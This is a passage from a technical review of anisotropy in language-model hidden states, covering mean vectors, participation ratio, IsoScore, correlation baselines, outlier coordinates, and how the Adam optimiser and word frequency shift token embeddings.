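The other experiment tracked queries and keys through the training of MultiBERT, a set of BERT replications with published checkpoints. In almost every head, the average query and the average key came to point in similar or opposite directions, mostly similar in the early layers and opposite in the last ones. This alignment is unlikely to be chance, since random directions in a head's 64 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of only 0.125. The product of the two averages grew in magnitude, and attention became sharper in all layers. Training runs with other random seeds gave comparable results.

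The causal link between these measured trends is an inference. Godey and colleagues suggest that training favours sharp attention and that this makes queries and keys drift away from the origin. Their evidence is the growing product q̄ · k̄, a term that cancels in the softmax. The argument still works if keys differ mainly in how far they extend along their average direction. A key that is cⱼ times the average then contributes (cⱼ − 1) q̄ · k̄ to the third term, so better alignment sharpens attention. Godey and colleagues did not measure whether keys vary in this way.

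They acknowledge that they show correlations rather than causes, and that sharp attention might be possible without anisotropy. They could not follow speech or image models through training because they lacked published checkpoints, so extending their account to these models is conjecture.

A measurement on Mistral-7B supports a looser connection between the hidden states and attention. The model's attention keys depend on only a 1,024-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional state. If the states were evenly spread, a quarter of their squared length would lie in that subspace. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) reports 3.74 times that share at the first layer and 1.40 times at the last, out of a possible 4. The states therefore lie disproportionately in the directions that attention uses, but this would also happen if the attention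 weights had adapted to states that were already uneven.

### Is the cone only a shared mean?

A high average cosine similarity may reflect only a nonzero mean vector. Subtracting the mean largely removed the cone in Wang's single-layer model, and Godey and colleagues cite earlier work in which it made the hidden states of language models almost perfectly isotropic.

They reply that anisotropy does not always increase with the length of the mean vector. For each model, they tested whether layers with a longer mean vector also had a higher average cosine similarity. They found no significant correlation in HuBERT, MANTa-LM, GPT-2, and one version each of Whisper and CANINE.

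This reply is weak because the cosine depends on the length of the mean vector relative to the length of the states, and both can change from layer to layer. If the mean vector doubles in length while the deviations from it triple, the average cosine falls. Many of these models also have only a dozen or so layers, so a real correlation could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Godey and colleagues themselves note that the test may not suit such noisy data.

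The interpretation of the image models also changed between versions. In the 2024 paper, the cone tracks the mean in vision transformers but generally not in convolutional networks. The earlier version, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2023), reports the opposite, so neither statement is safe to rely on.

A fairer test would use the mean-norm ratio from *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), which is the length of the mean hidden state divided by the average length of the hidden states. If all states have the same length, the square of this ratio is the average cosine.

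Some recent models have only a weak cone. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the final token's state across different prompts and finds an average cosine of about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model, with little change between layers. The average for Pythia is about 0.8, but it excludes the last layer, where Machina and Mercer found that the cosine drops. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the states of different tokens stay nearly at right angles throughout training, whichever optimiser is used. This result is averaged over all layers, so a few layers could still have a cone, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that training always creates one.

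### Uneven variance around the mean

Many networks remain anisotropic after the mean is subtracted, which is the better reply to the objection. In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) centred the hidden states and computed the share of variance along the largest direction, which is the inverse of the stable rank. They compared encoders such as BERT, which read a whole text at once, with decoders such as GPT-2, Llama 2, OPT and Falcon, which predict it token by token. The share was fairly similar across the layers of encoders, but in decoders it was low near the first and last layers and high in the middle.

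Recent open-weight models can be much more extreme. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, ran text in ten languages through 21 base models. For each model, they report the average cosine between random states and the number of principal components needed for 98% of the variance. They counted components only at the layer where one of their measures of sharing between languages peaks, so the counts don't describe the whole network.

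| Model | Average cosine | Components for 98% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine, but OPT spreads its variance over thousands of directions, while Qwen3 concentrates nearly all of it in two. The comparison supports both sides of the argument, because OPT's high cosine comes from a shared mean, whereas subtracting the mean from Qwen3's representations would leave them extremely anisotropic. All the Qwen3 models showed this concentration, as did SmolLM3 and the BLOOM models with at least a billion parameters. The division between concentrated and spread-out models remained when Holmström and colleagues lowered the threshold to 90%.

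A small number of unusual tokens could produce such figures. In many transformers, the first token of a text acts as an attention sink: other tokens attend to it heavily regardless of which token it is. Its state can be far larger than the rest. Suppose one token in a hundred has a state 100 times as long as the others, and all these long states point the same way. That direction then holds about 99% of the variance, even if the other tokens spread evenly. Neither the component counts nor the share of the largest direction can distinguish this case from a cloud that is flat throughout. But a few such tokens would hardly affect the average cosine, because it weights every pair of tokens equally.

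The vectors that individual layers add to the residual stream are less concentrated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that the contributions of one layer in a Llama model cluster in about 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions. They are clearly anisotropic, but they span far more than two directions.

The studies disagree on which layers are the most anisotropic. Ethayarajh found the highest cosine similarity in the last layer of GPT-2, whereas in the decoders studied by Razzhigaev and colleagues, the leading direction's share of the variance peaks in the middle layers. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that cosine similarity in Llama models jumps at the second layer and then declines. In *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026), a model of genomic sequences becomes steadily more isotropic up to layers 9 and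 10, where its effective rank reaches roughly 1,600. Isotropy and effective rank then drop sharply at layer 11, and isotropy stays low in later layers. Some of the disagreement comes from mixing centred and uncentred measures, but there is no sign that all trained networks share a single profile.

### What happens during training

Razzhigaev and colleagues measured anisotropy at intermediate checkpoints of BLOOM-3B and Pythia-2.8B, because measuring only finished models can't show whether training caused it. In both models, the share of variance along the direction of greatest variance grew during training and then levelled off.

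They also estimated the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the states lie. The method compares each state's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with its distance to the second nearest, r₂. On a surface of dimension D, the probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds a value m is m⁻ᴰ. For example, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points in two dimensions, but for only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Fitting this formula to the observed ratios gives an estimate of D.

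Across six models from the BLOOM, Pythia and TinyLlama families, this dimension rose sharply early in training and later declined. The leading direction can therefore gain variance while the states are still expanding into new dimensions. The decline did not begin at the end of the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate increases.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found a similar reversal in the spectrum. They used covariance eigenvalues to track the effective rank of centred last-layer states in OLMo-2 and Pythia models. The rank collapsed during warm-up, grew two- to threefold, then fell again as variance concentrated along the dominant directions. Intermediate layers went through the same phases. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model may have started another cycle late in training,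 so the last measured phase need not be the final one.

In later training stages, fine-tuning on example answers or human preferences raised the effective rank, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it. Whether training seems to increase anisotropy therefore depends on which two checkpoints a study compares.

Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) give the clearest before-and-after comparison in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*. Starting from random weights, they trained the architecture of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 1,024 coordinates per state, to forecast time series. Within 500 training steps, the effective rank, averaged over all 28 layers, fell from about 440 to about 10. Neither a shared mean nor an extreme first token can explain this fall, because they centred the states and excluded the first position to avoid the attention sink.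 The forecasts improved over the same period, so the collapse was not a sign of failed training.

This provides the measurement at random weights that was missing for Wang's network and the Mamba models, and it shows that variance became far more concentrated during training with no penalty to cause it. The loss was also not the usual one for predicting words, so the collapse doesn't require a vocabulary with rare words.

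However, the data may account for much of the low final value. Roger and colleagues also measured the pretrained Qwen3 model before any training on time series. With the same weights, its effective rank was about 165 on text but only about 50 on time series. Time series probably vary in fewer ways than text does, so a network trained on text from random weights might keep using many more directions. The experiment covers only one architecture, and effective rank alone cannot show whether the coordinates became more correlated or a few of them came to vary much more than the rest.

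## How to read off-diagonal correlations

A low average correlation between coordinates only loosely constrains how evenly a state spreads over its directions, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. Wang's single-layer network is a good test case because the paper reports both a mean absolute correlation of 0.027 and a participation ratio (PR) of 398 for the same 2,496-coordinate state. Wang concludes from the correlation that the coordinates are "near-independent". The calculations below use the published figures to check this conclusion. They are not results from the paper, and some need an extra assumption.

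### What chance alone produces

Two unrelated coordinates still show some correlation in a finite sample. If a study measures n independent states, the sample correlation r of two independent normal coordinates roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

mean |r| ≈ √(2/(πn))

For the 16,000 states in Wang's principal component analysis, this gives 0.006. The measured 0.027 is more than four times as large.

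The largest correlation needs its own baseline, since 2,496 coordinates form 3.1 million pairs and a few of them will have a fairly high correlation by chance. *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* (2011) proves that the largest absolute correlation among d independent coordinates approaches 2√(ln d / n) when the sample size n is large. With d = 2,496 and n = 16,000, this limit is 0.044. The paper also derives the distribution around the limit, which gives a chance of less than one in a thousand that the largest value exceeds 0.05. Wang's maximum of 0.61 therefore reflects a real relation between two coordinates.

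Both baselines assume that the states are independent of each other, which is not true of neighbouring tokens in a text. In Wang's network, the cosine between adjacent states is still 0.31 after subtracting the mean, and it fades to about zero by a distance of 256 tokens. Suppose two unrelated coordinates both have autocorrelation ρ(k), meaning that each correlates at this level with its own value k tokens later. The variance of r then grows from 1/n to about

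(1 + 2 Σₖ ρ(k)²) / n

Wang doesn't give numbers for the values in between. If ρ(k) started at 0.31 and shrank by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 30 tokens, the expression in brackets would be about 4. Then 16,000 neighbouring states would be equivalent to about 4,000 independent ones, and the noise baseline would double to 0.013.

The paper also doesn't specify how many states were used to compute the correlations, as opposed to the principal components. Noise alone would produce a mean of 0.027 with about 870 independent states. Under the same assumption, one training window of 2,048 tokens would be equivalent to only about 510 independent states. If Wang used a single window, the average correlation is no higher than expected by chance. If the sample was 16,000 states, most of the 0.027 reflects real correlation.

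### Many small correlations add up

Suppose that someone standardises every coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The covariance matrix is then the correlation matrix, and its eigenvalues add up to d. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of all squared entries in the matrix. The diagonal contributes d, and the d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries contribute their squared correlations. If m is the mean of r² over all pairs, then

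PR = d² / (d + d(d − 1)m) = d / (1 + (d − 1)m)

Correlations too small to notice in any single pair can greatly lower the participation ratio because m, the mean of r², is multiplied by d − 1. m is at least the square of the mean of |r|, which is 0.027² ≈ 0.00073 for Wang's network. The participation ratio of the standardised state is therefore at most about 885, or 35% of the width. If the correlations follow a normal distribution, m is π/2 times this minimum and the participation ratio is about 650. A few large correlations like the 0.61 would lower it further.

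The effect of a given average correlation also depends on the width. The table gives the participation ratio as a share of the width, calculated for standardised coordinates with normally distributed correlations.

| Mean absolute correlation | 768 coordinates | 2,496 coordinates | 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89% | 72% | 61% |
| 0.025 | 57% | 29% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 9% | 6% |
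| 0.1 | 8% | 2.5% | 1.5% |

If the pairs of coordinates in a 4,096-coordinate state have an average correlation of 0.1, which most people would call weak, the participation ratio is only about 63. Two studies could therefore truthfully describe the same state differently, one as weakly correlated and the other as concentrated in a small fraction of its directions.

### Unequal variances lower the participation ratio too

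The coordinates of a real hidden state don't all have the same variance. Huang gives the relation between the participation ratio and the covariances for the general case, which can be rearranged as

PR/d = (mean variance)² / (mean squared variance + (d − 1) × mean squared covariance)

The participation ratio falls if coordinates are correlated, but it also falls if some vary much more than others. Only the first effect shows up in the off-diagonal correlations.

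Wang's figures show how much a single coordinate can affect the participation ratio. The total variance of the state is the mean squared length minus the squared length of the mean vector. The lengths have a mean of 132 and a standard deviation of about 9, and the mean vector has length 107, so the total variance is 132² + 9² − 107² ≈ 6,060, an average of 2.4 for each of the 2,496 coordinates. The most variable coordinate has a standard deviation of 11.3, so its variance is 128, about 50 times the average. Deleting it would raise the participation ratio from 398 to at least 460 without changing any correlation among the other coordinates.

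Holmström and colleagues found that two principal components hold 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B. Unequal variances alone could explain this. Two of 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates would hold that share if their standard deviations were about 320 times as large as those of the rest. The finding is therefore compatible with correlations near zero, though it does not show that Qwen3-8B has such coordinates.

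The simplest way to separate the effect of correlation from that of unequal variances is to compute the participation ratio from both the covariance matrix and the correlation matrix, since the latter ignores unequal variances. Wang reports only one value, and nothing in the paper suggests that the coordinates were standardised first. The 398 and the ceiling of 885 therefore describe different matrices, and we can't tell from the gap between them how much of the concentration comes from correlation.

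### IsoScore* is the same quantity on another scale

IsoScore* depends only on the participation ratio (PR) and the width d, so it doesn't give evidence about isotropy that is independent of PR. Bernas and colleagues show that the eigenvalues, once scaled to length √d, add up to √(d × PR). Their squared distance from a list of d ones is therefore 2d − 2√(d × PR). The next steps of the formula reduce this to PR/d, and the last step rescales it to (PR − 1)/(d − 1) so that the scale starts at 0.

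For a wide state, IsoScore is almost exactly PR/d, so the percentages in the table above are also approximate IsoScores for standardised coordinates. Reporting both the participation ratio and IsoScore* for the same covariance matrix is therefore redundant.

The score can also fall unexpectedly when someone removes dominant directions to find out what causes the anisotropy. Bernas and colleagues give an example with four eigenvalues: 100, 10, 1 and 0.001. The first two account for 99% of the variance, and the score is 0.073. Removing them lowers the score almost to zero, because the remaining two eigenvalues differ by a factor of 1,000. A lower score after the removal therefore does not show that the removed directions did not contribute to the anisotropy.

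### Small samples make states look less isotropic

Participation ratios and IsoScores are too low when the sample is small. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate rule for a table of P inputs and Q neurons:

1/PR(sample) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true)

They compare it to electrical resistances in parallel, where the smallest one limits the total. The rule assumes centred data in which all rows have similar lengths, as do all columns. The rule includes the term 1/Q because neuroscientists can record only some of the neurons in a brain region. Researchers can read every coordinate of an artificial network, so they need only the correction for the number of inputs.

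The correction is small for Wang's network. With 16,000 independent states, the participation ratio rises from 398 to about 408, and with the equivalent of 4,000 it rises to about 440. The bias is far worse when there are fewer states than coordinates. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* demonstrates this with artificial data in 768 dimensions, where the true score is 0.86. By Chun and colleagues' rule, a sample of 700 points would score only about 0.44. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* advises using far more points than dimensions and warns that the problem affects nearly all earlier work on isotropy.

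Chun and colleagues trace the bias to the usual formula, which averages products of entries in the table. Some products use the same input or the same neuron twice, which makes the average too high or too low. Their estimator leaves these products out. One version corrects only for the sampling of inputs, which suits artificial networks. In tests on brain recordings and a large language model, the corrected estimates stayed about the same as the sample size changed.

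### Would randomly turned axes look the same?

Wang's network treats its own coordinates differently from other directions, so the low correlation between them might show that training arranged information along these axes. To test this, one can randomly rotate the axes while keeping the hidden states fixed, then compare the correlations between the new coordinates with the original ones.

A rotation leaves the sum of all squared entries in the covariance matrix unchanged at Σλₖ². In a wide state, a random rotation also makes the variances of the coordinates nearly equal. If T is the total variance, each coordinate has a variance of about T/d, and the diagonal contributes about T²/d to the sum. The remainder, Σλₖ² − T²/d, comes from the d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries. Dividing by the number of these entries and by (T/d)², which converts squared covariances into squared correlations, gives

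mean r² ≈ 1/PR − 1/d

With random axes, a participation ratio of 398 and a width of 2,496 give a mean r² of 0.0021. If the correlations are roughly normal, their mean absolute value is about 0.037. The measured 0.027 is only about a quarter lower, so most of the "near-decorrelation" would remain if random axes replaced the network's own.

Even this difference is hard to interpret, because the variances of the network's coordinates are so unequal, ranging from 1.1 to 128. After a random rotation, most variances would lie within about 13% of the average. The rotation doesn't change the overall unevenness of the cloud, so making the variances more equal increases the correlations. The network's own axes could therefore have lower correlations simply because some coordinates vary much more than others.

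Standardising the coordinates before the rotation removes this complication. The earlier formula for standardised coordinates can be written as 1/PR = (1 + (d − 1)m)/d. Subtracting 1/d leaves (d − 1)m/d, which is almost exactly m. A random rotation therefore leaves the mean squared correlation of a standardised state practically unchanged, so we can use this number to describe the shape of the cloud but not to tell whether the network's own axes are special.

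The network's coordinates do seem to differ from random directions, but the low average correlation is weaker evidence for this than the variances and the maximum correlation. A hundredfold range of variances would almost certainly not occur with random axes. A maximum correlation of 0.61 would almost certainly not occur either, since rotated coordinates with Wang's spectrum should have a maximum of about 0.3 or less.

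Low correlation between coordinates also does not mean that each one represents a separate property of the input. Suppose that position and speed are independent normal variables with variance 1. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent normal variables with variance 1, but both mix position with speed. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove a more general result for LeJEPA, a training method that explicitly pushes states towards an isotropic normal distribution. If the underlying variables of the data are independent and normal, and change in a simple linear way from one view to the next, the best possible network recovers them only up to a rotation or reflection, so its coordinates can be independent and still mix all the underlying variables.

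### Weak pairs can hide strong joint structure

Typical pairs of coordinates can be weakly correlated even when each coordinate is completely predictable from the others. For example, 1,000 independent signals of equal variance could lie along 1,000 perpendicular directions of a 2,496-dimensional space, with nothing in the other directions. Rotating the axes at random mixes all the signals into every coordinate. The participation ratio is 1,000, so the formula for random axes gives a mean absolute correlation of about 0.02, lower than in Wang's network. But almost any 1,000 coordinates are enough to calculate all the others exactly, as linear functions. This dependence would not be obvious from a list of pairwise correlations.

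Wang's network has a milder form of the same structure. If its coordinates were exactly uncorrelated, the eigenvalues would equal the coordinate variances, and none could be below the smallest variance, 1.1. But the last 397 principal components together account for only 1% of the total variance, averaging about 0.15 each. Sampling noise also spreads the eigenvalues, but with 16,000 independent states it would lower the smallest ones only to about 0.4. Many weighted sums of coordinates therefore vary less than any single coordinate does. This makes some coordinates partly predictable from the rest, so "near-independent" may describe a typical pair but not the state as a whole.

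Schneidman, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, found a similar pattern in a salamander's retina. They recorded 40 cells while the retina responded to films of natural scenes, and noted whether each cell fired in each 20-millisecond step. Ninety percent of the correlations between pairs of cells were between −0.02 and 0.1. For most pairs, assuming that the two cells fired independently was accurate to within a few percent.

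The independence assumption failed badly for the whole group. Seven cells fired in the same step about 1,000 times as often as independence would predict. Ten cells fired together several times a minute, although independent cells would do so about once in three weeks. The errors were also large for specific patterns within a group of ten cells. One pattern was predicted to occur once in three years but occurred once a minute.

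Schneidman and colleagues tested whether this requires interactions among three or more cells at a time by building the least structured model that reproduces each cell's firing rate and all the pairwise correlations. In groups of ten cells, the model captured about 90% of the total departure from independence, so pairwise correlations, added up across many pairs, accounted for most of the joint structure. Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014) extended this approach to as many as 120 cells in *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, and likewise found that even in groups of ten, the interactions were too strong to treat as small corrections to independence.

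There is no reason to expect errors of the same size in hidden states. The retinal cells either fire or stay silent, and most of their correlations are positive, which makes joint firing more likely. The coordinates of a hidden state take continuous values, and their correlations can be positive or negative. But the retina shows that an average over pairs is a poor guide to the whole group's behaviour, even in a system where pairs hold most of the information.

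The spread of the correlations can matter more than their average. *Second type of criticality in the brain uncovers rich multiple-neuron dynamics* examines recordings from the motor cortex of macaques, where pairwise correlations are weak on average but vary widely. It relates the spread of covariances to how close the network's dynamics are to instability. In the model that fits the data, many patterns of activity are nearly unstable, which also explains why the recorded activity is low-dimensional. Averaging activity over the whole population hides these dynamics.

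### Average cosine measures the offset

Average cosine similarity, the basis of most claims about a narrow cone, depends on different features of the state. If h and h′ are two randomly chosen states with mean vector μ, their deviations from μ average out, so their average dot product is ‖μ‖². If the states also have similar lengths, then

average cosine ≈ ‖μ‖² / mean ‖h‖²

This is why the mean vector alone can account for the plateau near 0.65 in Wang's network.

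The off-diagonal correlations don't appear in the formula. Ethayarajh's finding that GPT-2's last-layer states are nearly parallel is therefore evidence about the mean vector and doesn't contradict a claim of decorrelation.

The squared length of the mean vector is a sum over coordinates, and a few coordinates can contribute most of it. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, tested this by splitting the cosine of two states u and v into one term per coordinate, uⱼvⱼ / (‖u‖‖v‖). They averaged each term over 500,000 pairs of tokens in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four transformers with 768 coordinates per state. In the two layers of each model with the highest average cosine, the top three coordinates contributed 81% to more than 99% of that average. For Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give every word one fixed vector, the top three contributed 8% to 30%.

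XLNet is the extreme case. In its last layer, one coordinate has a mean of 180, while the other 767 average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77, so the layer's "cone" lies almost entirely along one axis. Even if the large coordinate never varied, it would raise the average cosine to about 0.99, whatever the correlations among the others.

A coordinate with a large but constant value would add about the same amount to every cosine and leave the ranking of token pairs by similarity intact, but one that also varies strongly can change the ranking. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the top coordinate and compared the new cosines with the old ones across the same pairs of tokens. The new cosines explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones in BERT's layer 11 and less than 3% in XLNet's last layer, so the full cosine there had mostly depended on one coordinate. In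 the input layers of most of the models, removing the top coordinate made almost no difference.

A large contribution to the cosine is a poor guide to a coordinate's importance for a model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones that affected the predictions most. This may not hold for other architectures, since Wang and Reid found that removing the dominant coordinate changed every correct answer in Mamba-2.

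Timkey and van Schijndel's proposed remedy is to standardise every coordinate before computing cosines. The cosines then agreed better with people's judgements of word similarity, and later layers no longer seemed to represent words worse than earlier ones. Standardising doesn't change the Pearson correlations between coordinates, because these already ignore each coordinate's mean and scale. Outlier dimensions can therefore dominate the average cosine and the participation ratio of the covariance matrix without affecting the off-diagonal correlations.

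### What a study should report

Most of the ambiguities above would disappear if studies of trained networks reported the following:

- Which hidden state they measured, how many states they used, how many separate texts these came from, and whether they included the first token of each text.
- The length of the mean vector and the typical length of a state, and for each measure whether they subtracted the mean first.
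- The distribution of the off-diagonal correlations, including the mean of |r|, the mean of r² and the largest value, over all pairs or a sample of known size.
- The range of the coordinates' variances, and the share of the total variance in the few largest.
- The participation ratio of both the covariance matrix and the correlation matrix, with the width of the state and a correction for sample size.
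- How well the other coordinates together predict each coordinate on new data, since no average over pairs can show this.
- The same measurements for the network before training, for randomly rotated axes, and for data in which each coordinate is shifted along the text by a different amount. The shift breaks the relations between coordinates but keeps most of the similarity between neighbouring tokens, so it gives a realistic noise baseline.

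## What causes anisotropy: word frequency, the optimiser or attention

Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy comes from the architecture or from training choices. The question is hard partly because the mean vector, the uneven spectrum and the outlier coordinates (those with far larger values than the rest) may have different causes. The candidates are the skewed frequencies of words, the optimiser and attention, which may create a shared offset. Experiments on the optimiser are the most informative, because researchers can replace it without changing the rest of the network.

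### How rare tokens come to drift together

A language model scores each token i in its vocabulary by the dot product of the final hidden state h with a vector eᵢ, the token's output embedding. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ. The loss is −ln pₜ, where t is the token that actually comes next, called the target. The gradient for each token's vector is

∂L/∂eᵢ = (pᵢ − δᵢₜ) h

where δᵢₜ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Gradient descent subtracts this gradient times the learning rate η. The target's vector therefore moves towards h by η(1 − pₜ)h, and every other token's vector moves away from h by ηpᵢh.

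In any one step, the embeddings of all the non-target tokens move in the same direction, away from the hidden state h. This is known as the "common enemy effect". A frequent token is often the target, so pulls towards h offset the pushes away from it. A rare token is almost never the target, so it receives mostly pushes. The hidden state changes from step to step, but if the states share a mean vector, the pushes add up and the rare tokens drift together in the direction opposite to that mean.

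BERT's vocabulary contains 994 placeholder tokens that never occurred in training, so the output layer could only push their vectors away. The vectors of rare tokens resemble these, with an average cosine similarity of 0.63, compared with 0.27 for the vectors of very frequent tokens.

In 2019, Gao and colleagues described the clustering of token vectors and called it representation degeneration. In 2022, Yu and colleagues linked it to the gradients of rare tokens. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, argue that the common enemy effect only partly explains the clustering, because it ignores the sizes of the updates to the token vectors.

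### Why Adam shifts the average token vector

The probabilities add up to 1, so the pushes on the non-target tokens exactly cancel the pull on the target. Under plain gradient descent, the updates sum to zero across the vocabulary, so the average token vector never moves. Momentum, which averages gradients over recent steps, doesn't change this.

Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square. It changes the weight by

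−η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The averages m still sum to zero across the vocabulary, but dividing them by different values of √v breaks the balance. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that v is roughly proportional to a token's frequency, with linear fits explaining 85% of the variation on average. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, its effective learning rate is therefore about 100 times as high.

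Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three tokens in its vocabulary, and the first token is the target. Suppose also that these probabilities equal the tokens' frequencies, that v is proportional to frequency, and that momentum has no effect. The table gives the updates as multiples of h, leaving out constant factors.

| Token | Probability | Gradient descent | Adam (divided by √frequency) |
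|---|---|---|---|
| First (target) | 0.7 | +0.30 | +0.36 |
| Second | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.45 |
| Third | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.32 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | about −0.4 |

Under Adam, the average of the three vectors moves away from h in this step, but one step doesn't establish a trend. The sum is +0.64 when the second token is the target and +1.56 when the third is. If h is the same each time, the three sums cancel exactly when weighted by how often each token is the target.

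The drift therefore lasts only if the predictions are systematically wrong, as they are early in training, when the model gives rare tokens too much probability. If it gives each of the three tokens a probability of one third, the average updates under gradient descent are about +0.37, −0.13 and −0.23, which still cancel. After division by the same square roots, the updates sum to about −0.6, so the average vector keeps moving away from h until the predictions improve. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's derivation proves that Adam's updates need not cancel, but it doesn't prove that they accumulate as they do in this example.

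Their remedy, Coupled Adam, replaces each token's v with the average over the vocabulary. This restores the cancellation while still normalising the size of the updates. They trained pairs of transformers that differed only in whether the token vectors were updated with standard Adam or Coupled Adam. They ran each setting three times for models with up to 760 million parameters and once for larger models. The isotropy score is the partition-function ratio that Machina and Mercer used for Pythia, where 1 means perfect isotropy.

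| Parameters, training tokens | Isotropy, standard → coupled | Mean vector as share of typical length | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million, 20 billion | 0.10 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.03 | 3.03 → 2.97 |
| 760 million, 20 billion | 0.28 → 0.94 | 0.73 → 0.01 | 2.68 → 2.65 |
| 1.3 billion, 26 billion | 0.50 → 0.96 | 0.45 → 0.03 | 2.433 → 2.448 |
| 1.3 billion, 105 billion | 0.40 → 0.82 | 0.43 → 0.09 | 2.278 → 2.277 |
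| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | 0.34 → 0.65 | 0.41 → 0.14 | 2.131 → 2.129 |

Changing one detail of the optimiser removed most of the shift, which is strong evidence that Adam's separate scaling causes it. In another test on the smallest model, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained the token vectors with gradient descent and momentum. The mean vector was then 1% to 2% as long as a typical token vector, and isotropy was at least 0.98, but the loss was slightly higher than with Coupled Adam.

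Some shift remains in the largest models and grows with more training. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect tied embeddings, because a shared matrix also receives gradients from the input side, which their analysis leaves out. As support, they cite the Pythia models, which are more isotropic and have untied embeddings. But Machina and Mercer measured Pythia's output matrix, which should drift under Adam whether or not the embeddings are tied, so the theory does not readily explain its high isotropy.

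The isotropy score also has the weakness that it depends on the length of the token vectors as well as their direction. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk raised the learning rate of the token vectors almost sixfold under Coupled Adam, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.01, although the mean vector was still only 6% as long as a typical token vector. The token vectors had become several times longer, and the exponentials in the partition function magnify differences between long vectors.

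### Does the drift carry over to hidden states?

The Coupled Adam experiments tested token vectors, and the effect on hidden states is less clear. With tied embeddings, an offset shared by all token vectors enters the first layer with every token. At the output, a shared offset adds the same amount to every score and cancels in the softmax, so it doesn't directly push hidden states in any direction.

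The drift differs between tokens, however. If rare tokens have moved furthest, a hidden state that points away from them lowers all their probabilities at once. A single offset shared by the hidden states could therefore rule out thousands of rare tokens. This would fit Wang's single-layer network, where the mean vector seems to work as a default guess. But adding an output bias to do the same job barely shortened that vector.

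Word frequency also can't explain the cones that Godey and colleagues found in speech models and in models that predict characters or bytes.

### How the optimiser singles out coordinates

Adam may also explain why a few coordinates of the hidden state become much larger than the rest. In principle, no coordinate of a transformer's residual stream is special. Layers read from the stream and write to it through weight matrices, so rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the predictions unchanged. A strong feature should then be spread over many coordinates.

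Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found otherwise in a 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached absolute values above 6, a threshold that picked out the extreme tails.

They tested for special axes with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. They calculated it across the coordinates of each state and averaged over many tokens. If features lie along random directions, the coordinates look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured values were far higher, but the same states had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. This test doesn't detect anisotropy, because a strongly anisotropic cloud can also have a kurtosis near 3 if its long directions don't line up with the axes.

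Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause by elimination. They replaced layer normalisation, which treats the coordinates separately, with a version that treats all directions alike, but the outliers remained. They also considered rounding error from limited numerical precision. Rotating the trained model's residual stream barely changed its loss, so its predictions did not depend on how numbers were rounded along particular axes.

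To test rounding during training as well, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In the first, all layers had the same rotation, and the outliers disappeared from the residual stream but reappeared in the rotated axes in which the layers computed. In the second, every layer had a different rotation, and only small traces of outliers remained. Both models performed as well as the original. The outliers therefore depend on the axes of the weight matrices, and they become large only when many layers share the same axes.

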